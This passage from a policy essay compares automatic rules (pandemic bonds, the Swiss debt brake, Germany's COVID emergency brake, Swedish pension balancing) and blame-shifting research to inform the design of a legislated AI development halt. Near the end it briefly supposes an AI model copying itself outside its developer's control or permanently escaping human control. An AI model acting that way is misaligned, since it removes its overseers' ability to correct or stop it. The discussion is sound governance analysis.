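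The bonds' first serious test was the Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 and lasted until June 2020. It killed nearly 2,300 people. Karin Strohecker of Reuters reported that 250 deaths would release $45 million and 750 would release more. The outbreak passed both figures within nine months, but the bonds paid nothing. Michael Bennett, a senior World Bank official, explained that a payout required "a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country". At least 20 people had to die in a second country, and only a handful died in Uganda, the one neighbor the outbreak reached.

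The facility also had cash that officials could hand out at their discretion. In a statement on ReliefWeb, the World Bank reported that the facility had approved up to $20 million of this cash within three days of a request from the Congolese government. Discretion was clearly faster than the formula here. But a bond payout took money from investors, who would hardly have bought the bonds if they had to trust World Bank staff to decide when to keep their money. The World Bank therefore needed a formula, and the United States and China would be in much the same position if they agreed on an AI halt.

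COVID-19 did trigger the bonds. The insurance news site Artemis reported that cases and deaths had far exceeded the required numbers by March 23, 2020, when the outbreak reached the required minimum duration of 12 weeks. It met the last condition on March 31, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. The company responsible for the calculations reported this in mid-April, and on April 27 the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million each. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) criticized the scheme as slow and late.

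A figure in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) partly undercuts this criticism. When the outbreak met the conditions, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the global total, so the money probably reached many of them before the worst of the outbreak. But those countries had few tests, so they must have had many more cases than they reported.

The World Bank settled the triggers for the bonds with its modelers and investors. The terms were public but very complicated. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) lists six elements, including a growth rate and, for some diseases, a ratio of confirmed cases. A Congolese voter would probably not have found these conditions, let alone objected to them in time. Nobody in Congo could appeal when the bonds failed to pay, and the World Bank could not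 rewrite a contract with investors halfway through. The facility closed in April 2021.

Bennett's answer fits the critics' account of depoliticization fairly well, because an official who had to explain an unwelcome result cited the terms. He also said the terms were meant to cover outbreaks that cross borders, but the people most at risk had no say in whether that was the right purpose.

### The Swiss debt brake

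The Swiss chose their rule much more democratically. The debt brake sets a ceiling on ordinary federal spending each year:

G = k × R

Here G is the ceiling, R is the revenue the government expects, and k is the economy's trend output divided by its expected output. Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs in a recession, when trend output is 2% higher than expected output. Then k is 1.02, and the government may spend 81.6 billion. In a boom, with k at 0.98, the same revenue would allow only 78.4 billion. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration explains that surpluses in good years have to offset deficits in bad ones.

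Parliament proposed the rule after public debt had nearly doubled as a share of GDP in a decade, and almost 85% of voters approved it in December 2001. They were voting more on the principle that the government should balance its budget over time, which anyone can understand, than on the value of k. That value depends on an estimate of the economy's trend, which specialists produce and hardly any voter could check.

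Most of the later arguments have been about exceptions. Parliament can raise the ceiling for extraordinary needs if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees, at least 101 of 200 in one and 24 of 46 in the other. It did this for COVID-19 and for refugees from Ukraine. The extra spending goes into a separate account, and later budgets normally have to make up for it within six years. Pandemic spending was too large to offset in that time, so Parliament extended the deadline to 2035.

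In 2024 the Swiss upper house refused to exempt 15 billion francs for the army and Ukraine from the debt brake. Military spending is contentious because it seems to be the only kind of public investment the rule has hurt.

The Swiss public has had several chances to reconsider the debt brake. The Federal Council's *The Swiss debt brake* (2013) reviewed the whole rule at the request of three members of parliament, and any group that collects 100,000 signatures can force a referendum on changing the constitution. The brake has probably survived partly because it seemed to work. Swissinfo's *Jury out on Swiss debt brake as global model* reported that in about a decade federal debt had fallen 20 billion francs below its 2005 peak.

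The Swiss debt brake may have narrowed public debate, since politicians now argue less about how much the country should borrow and more about what counts as extraordinary spending. But the formula is hard to blame for this, because 85% of voters already wanted a balanced budget. The Swiss also vote on national questions several times a year, so their experience is a weaker guide to how the public in other countries would treat a rule that only a legislature had approved.

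### Germany's emergency brake

In March 2021 Chancellor Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to bring back COVID-19 restrictions wherever infections rose above a set level. Some states did not follow through, so the federal parliament wrote the agreement into law. A district met the threshold when its seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three consecutive days. Two days later, as Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’* explains, limits on social contact and a curfew from 10 p.m. took effect there automatically. Schools had to stop teaching in person at a higher threshold of 165.

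Politicians set these numbers openly. The government's draft would have closed schools at 200, and the governing parties lowered this to 165 after loud public arguments. The law passed by 342 votes to 250, with 64 abstentions, and voters could look up who had supported it.

The federal law was much harder to challenge in court than the earlier curfews. State governments and local officials had imposed those, and administrative courts could strike them down, as one did in the Hanover region that April. The federal law was self-executing, so an infection count above 100 triggered a district's curfew without an official having to issue an order. Administrative courts could not overturn an act of parliament, so people who objected had to go to the Federal Constitutional Court.

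The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, asked the Federal Constitutional Court on April 24 to suspend the curfew. The court refused on May 5, but stressed in *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021) that this did not mean the curfew was constitutional. The law expired on June 30. The court upheld it in an order dated November 19 and published on November 30. Publication came 220 days after the application and five months after the last curfew under the law ended.

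The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) rejected the complaints but held that emergency measures against a pandemic must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect". In a companion case on school closures, reported by LabourNet (2021), the court also rejected the complaints but recognized for the first time that children have a right to schooling that they can assert against the state. These principles will constrain later governments, but they did not help someone who thought that a curfew in a particular district was pointless in May.

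A self-executing AI halt would not have exactly this effect everywhere. In the United States, for example, any federal district court can hold a law unconstitutional, and AI companies can afford excellent lawyers. But a judge would mostly consider whether Congress had the power to pass the law, not whether it made sense to halt the particular model. Congress could let courts consider the second question too by requiring an official to sign a short order giving the reasons for each halt. The halt could still begin at once.

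The metric also soon became outdated. As more Germans got vaccinated, an incidence of 100 meant fewer people in hospital, and in September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main measure for later restrictions. The brake had already lapsed by then, so nobody had to campaign for its repeal.

### Swedish pensions

Sweden's parliament adopted its automatic pension rule in 2001. Each year the pensions agency calculates a balance ratio, which the government then confirms. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical description of the balance ratio* gives a formula that amounts to

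balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

The contribution asset is an estimate of what future contributions are worth, the buffer fund is the system's savings, and the pension liability is what the system owes. Pensions normally rise each year by the growth in average wages minus 1.6 percentage points. If the ratio of the contribution asset plus the buffer fund to the pension liability falls below 1, pensions rise by less or fall.

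A limit of 1, the point where assets equal debts, depends on judgment even though it looks like plain arithmetic. The assets have no obvious value, so someone had to decide how to value decades of future contributions and whether to count the buffer fund at today's market price. Settergren (2019), in *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system*, describes the rule as an attempt to manage a conflict between financial stability and "social stability". Linking pensions to the total that workers pay in would have kept the finances safer, but pensioners would have lost out whenever the workforce shrank.

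The ratio first fell below 1 in 2008, when the buffer funds lost 21.3% of their value in the financial crisis, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2009). In billions of kronor, the sum was

(6,477 + 707) / 7,428 = 0.967

Because of lags in the calculation, pensions would not fall until 2010, an election year. The original formula would have cut them by about 4.5%. In 2009 parliament changed the formula to use the buffer fund's average value over three years. This raised the fund value used in the calculation from 707 billion kronor to about 821 billion, and the ratio of assets to liabilities to roughly 0.98. Pensions fell by 3% in 2010 instead, so a pensioner with 10,000 kronor a month lost 300 kronor rather than 450.

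The shortfall remained after the change. As the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2011) pointed out, adjusting more slowly at first means adjusting more later, and pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011.

Politicians softened the rule the first time it was going to hurt pensioners, and they did it before an election. This supports people who doubt that politicians can bind themselves. A kinder explanation is that one terrible year on the stock market is weak evidence of whether a pension system can pay its debts over several decades. Both explanations are probably true. Even after it was softened, the rule cut pensions by 3% and 4.3%, which no party would have wanted to propose.

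It is less clear whether voters could hold anyone responsible. The main parties of left and right had worked together to design the pension system and agree on the change, so an angry pensioner had no major party to switch to. Parliament has kept adjusting the rule since. The latest law, which the pensions magazine IPE calls a "gas" to go with the brake, shares out part of the surplus when the ratio exceeds 1.15. It follows an August 2025 deal between the parties.

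### The cases compared

| Rule | Who chose the number? | Open debate? | Who could challenge it once it took effect? | Did anyone change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic bonds | World Bank, with modelers and investors | Very little | Almost nobody, and no one in the affected countries | No. The facility closed in 2021 |
| Swiss debt brake | Parliament, then voters | Yes, with a referendum | Parliament, or citizens by a new referendum | Exceptions and longer repayment, but the basic rule remains |
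| German emergency brake | Federal parliament | Yes, though quickly | Only the Constitutional Court could overturn it | It expired after ten weeks, and parliament later changed the metric |
| Swedish pension balancing | Parliament, by agreement among the main parties | Partly, but the formula is technical | Parliament | Yes, before the first cut and again later |

The charge of concealment is weak for Switzerland and Germany, where legislators debated the rule in public and voters could see what they had decided. It is stronger for the pandemic bonds. Sweden is in between, since parliament published everything but few pensioners can have known how the agency valued future contributions (the "contribution asset"). The difference seems to depend on whether an ordinary person could state the rule in a sentence. Germany's threshold of "100 per 100,000" was simple enough for everyday conversation,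 unlike Sweden's contribution asset.

In these cases, rules were adjusted when the people affected could vote for the body that controlled them. Swedish pensioners and Swiss taxpayers vote for the parliaments that control their rules, and both parliaments made adjustments. Congolese villagers had no vote at the World Bank, and the rule that affected them did not change. The 3% deficit limit is closer to the World Bank case, because voters in one country cannot change it by themselves. For AI, this suggests that lawmakers would adjust a national halt law in response to citizens and companies in their own country, while people elsewhere who shared the risk would have no vote, like the Congolese villagers.

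Germany also had open debate but little accountability. Parliament debated the number more fiercely than in any of the other cases, but a person stuck at home under the curfew had almost nowhere to complain. A legislature that debated an AI halt well could make the same mistake of leaving the people affected with almost nowhere to complain.

Hardly any of the important changes made after these rules were enacted made them stricter, which should worry defenders of formulas. Switzerland relaxed its debt brake for the first three years because the budget started out too far in deficit to comply, and later gave itself more time to repay the pandemic debt. Sweden softened the first cut, and Germany let its brake lapse as infections fell. German legislators did tighten the limit for schools, but they did so while drafting the law. Four cases are too few to prove much, and some of the loosening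 was sensible. Still, the people a rule hurts have a strong reason to ask for changes, while those it protects often don't know it.

### Whether delegation protects politicians from blame

Following a rule doesn't protect officials from blame if voters still hold them responsible for the result. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) tested whether people blame politicians less when other bodies manage a service. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town and gave each person one of four descriptions of who managed the repairs. Participants then rated how much the town's politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

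| Who managed the repairs | Average blame |
|---|---|
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |
| A private firm under contract | 77.9 |
| A separate unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| No information | 75.4 |

Politicians received about 4 points less blame when the separate unit managed the repairs than when they managed them themselves, though with 250 people in each group the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 points. The reduction with a private firm was too small to distinguish from chance. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that contracting out did reduce blame, though the effects were mostly weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea.

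Delegation reduced politicians' blame only slightly. Even when a separate unit did the work, people put their blame at 76 out of 100. Delegation also didn't reduce blame compared with giving people no information. People blamed politicians most when reminded that the politicians were in charge. A minister who never mentions an AI formula might therefore avoid as much blame as one who keeps pointing out that the formula made the decision.

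A formula differs from a unit or a firm because it gives people nobody else to blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports the closest experiment. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split, with 9 points each for that player and a partner and 1 point each for the other two. One of those two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

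Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.3 points to punishment. When they let a partner decide and the partner chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.3 points, and the partner took most of the punishment. In another version, players could leave the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked it, they lost 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 for choosing it directly. Passing the decision to a person removed about 69% of the player's punishment, and passing it to the die removed about 36%.

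On this evidence, a rule would shield politicians from some blame, but less than an agency would. The comparison is loose, though, because a die is random, while a halt formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs and its writers can roughly foresee what it will do. That should leave them with more of the blame. But a legislature that passes a formula in 2027 cannot know which company will trigger it in 2029, so it may look less guilty than a player who rolls a die and watches it land.

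The person who runs a formula might also become a scapegoat. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* that people shifted blame even to a go-between who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not to one who merely started a random draw. An auditor with some choice, such as deciding which computing jobs count as capabilities work, might therefore be blamed for a halt, though one who only counts days probably wouldn't be.

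Other experiments have had different results. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people solve puzzles that determined another participant's pay. They could rely on their own answers or delegate to an agent (a machine or another human), and the other participant could then reward or punish them for the result. After a failure, people who had relied on a machine received an average of 13.0 units of reward, compared with 8.5 for those who had relied on themselves. Relying on another human made almost no difference (8.3 compared with 7.3).

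The puzzle result looks like the opposite of the Zurich result, where delegating to a person worked best. A likely reason is that the partners in Zurich chose to be selfish, while the human agents in the puzzle experiment had only made mistakes. If people mainly punish bad intentions, they would feel little anger at a formula, or at the people who wrote it as long as they seemed honest. However, the puzzle result only narrowly passed the usual statistical test, and it concerns amounts of less than a euro.

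Evidence suggests that public bodies are less able to avoid blame by relying on algorithms. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they held an organization more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside. A regulator that used a private company's capability index as its metric might therefore escape some blame, even if it had set the limit itself.

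Judgments about responsibility do not always change behavior. Participants in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) held people less responsible for a decision if those people had followed advice from a human rather than an AI, but did not punish them less. Similarly, voters might tell a pollster that a minister was only partly to blame for a disaster and still vote the minister out.

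Letting citizens choose the number could also protect politicians from blame. In a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, Lee and Kim (2024, *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*) found that people blamed the government less for a failed public service if citizens had helped to design it. A politician might therefore want a citizens' assembly to set a limit on AI risk just to avoid blame, though that would not make an assembly a bad way to set one. A treaty could also help politicians avoid blame. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025, *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations*) argue that governments can shift blame for a bank rescue to the European Union, especially among citizens who already dislike the EU. An American president might similarly blame an unpopular halt on a treaty with China.

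None of these experiments tested a formula with a published limit. Researchers could test one fairly cheaply by telling one group that a minister had allowed a dangerous model to go ahead, another that an agency had, and a third that a rule parliament had passed two years earlier had, then asking each group whom it blamed. For now, the claim that formulas protect politicians from blame is plausible but comes mostly from research on agencies, and the protection may be small.

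### How an AI halt would differ

The designers of an AI halt would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, while the designers of earlier rules had more experience to draw on. Several Swiss cantons had used debt brakes before the federal government did, and Germany had a year of infection figures. But experience can also mislead. The pandemic bonds suited an outbreak like the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which spread through three West African countries, but they missed an outbreak that stayed almost entirely in one country. If the designers of an AI halt based the formula on the worst incident so far, such as a large cyberattack, they could easily miss a different kind of danger.

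Madhav and colleagues address a similar problem in the first weeks of an epidemic, when data are sparse and a finely tuned number may be useless. They suggest that simple yes-or-no triggers, such as whether a new virus is spreading steadily from person to person, may be more useful at that stage. An AI law could likewise halt work if a model copies itself outside its developer's control, without waiting for anyone to estimate a probability. A trigger like this is also much easier for voters to understand, but it goes off only after something alarming has happened.

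The earlier rules also relied on fairly routine measurements. People argued about what an infection count meant, but it came from local health offices, which had no commercial stake in it. The World Health Organization did not profit if the pandemic bonds failed to pay. Much of the data for an AI halt would come from the companies that the rule might stop, so they would have both the ability and a reason to influence the result. Outside auditors would help, as they do in finance, but they would have to learn to measure systems that the companies understand better.

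Delay would also be a problem for an AI halt. The Swedish pension formula uses figures that are two years old, and the pandemic bonds took almost four weeks to allocate money after the last condition was met. Sweden's lag gave parliament time to think before pensions fell. A two-year lag would make an AI halt useless, because the company would have replaced the dangerous model several times by then.

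No rival country gained an advantage when the Swiss limited their spending or when a German district closed its restaurants at night. An American AI halt would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up, and every company that faced one would say so. The Swiss rule's exception for unusual circumstances is a worrying precedent. According to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration, 2027 will be the first year in seven without extraordinary financing needs, so the exception was in use nearly continuously from the start of the pandemic. Competition with China could last much longer than that. If an AI law allowed exceptions for national security, officials might invoke one at every halt.

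A flawed AI formula could also do far more harm than these earlier rules. Sweden could restore its pensions when the economy recovered, and Switzerland can repay its pandemic debt by 2035. Germans could not get back the weeks of school or the evenings they lost, but the curfew ended, and the judges' reasoning will guide the next one. In each country, people could see what the rule had done and use that to improve it. If an AI formula failed to stop a model that then permanently escaped human control, nobody could amend the formula afterward.

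A legislature could get some of that experience without the risk by running the formula for several months before making it binding. Auditors would take the measurements and publish which companies would have had to stop, when, and by what margin. Companies would complain about real results, outsiders could find cases the metric had missed, and legislators would have to say whether they approved of the results. But companies could also use the trial to learn how to stay just under the limit, and if AI progress is as fast as supporters of a halt fear, several months may be too long to wait.
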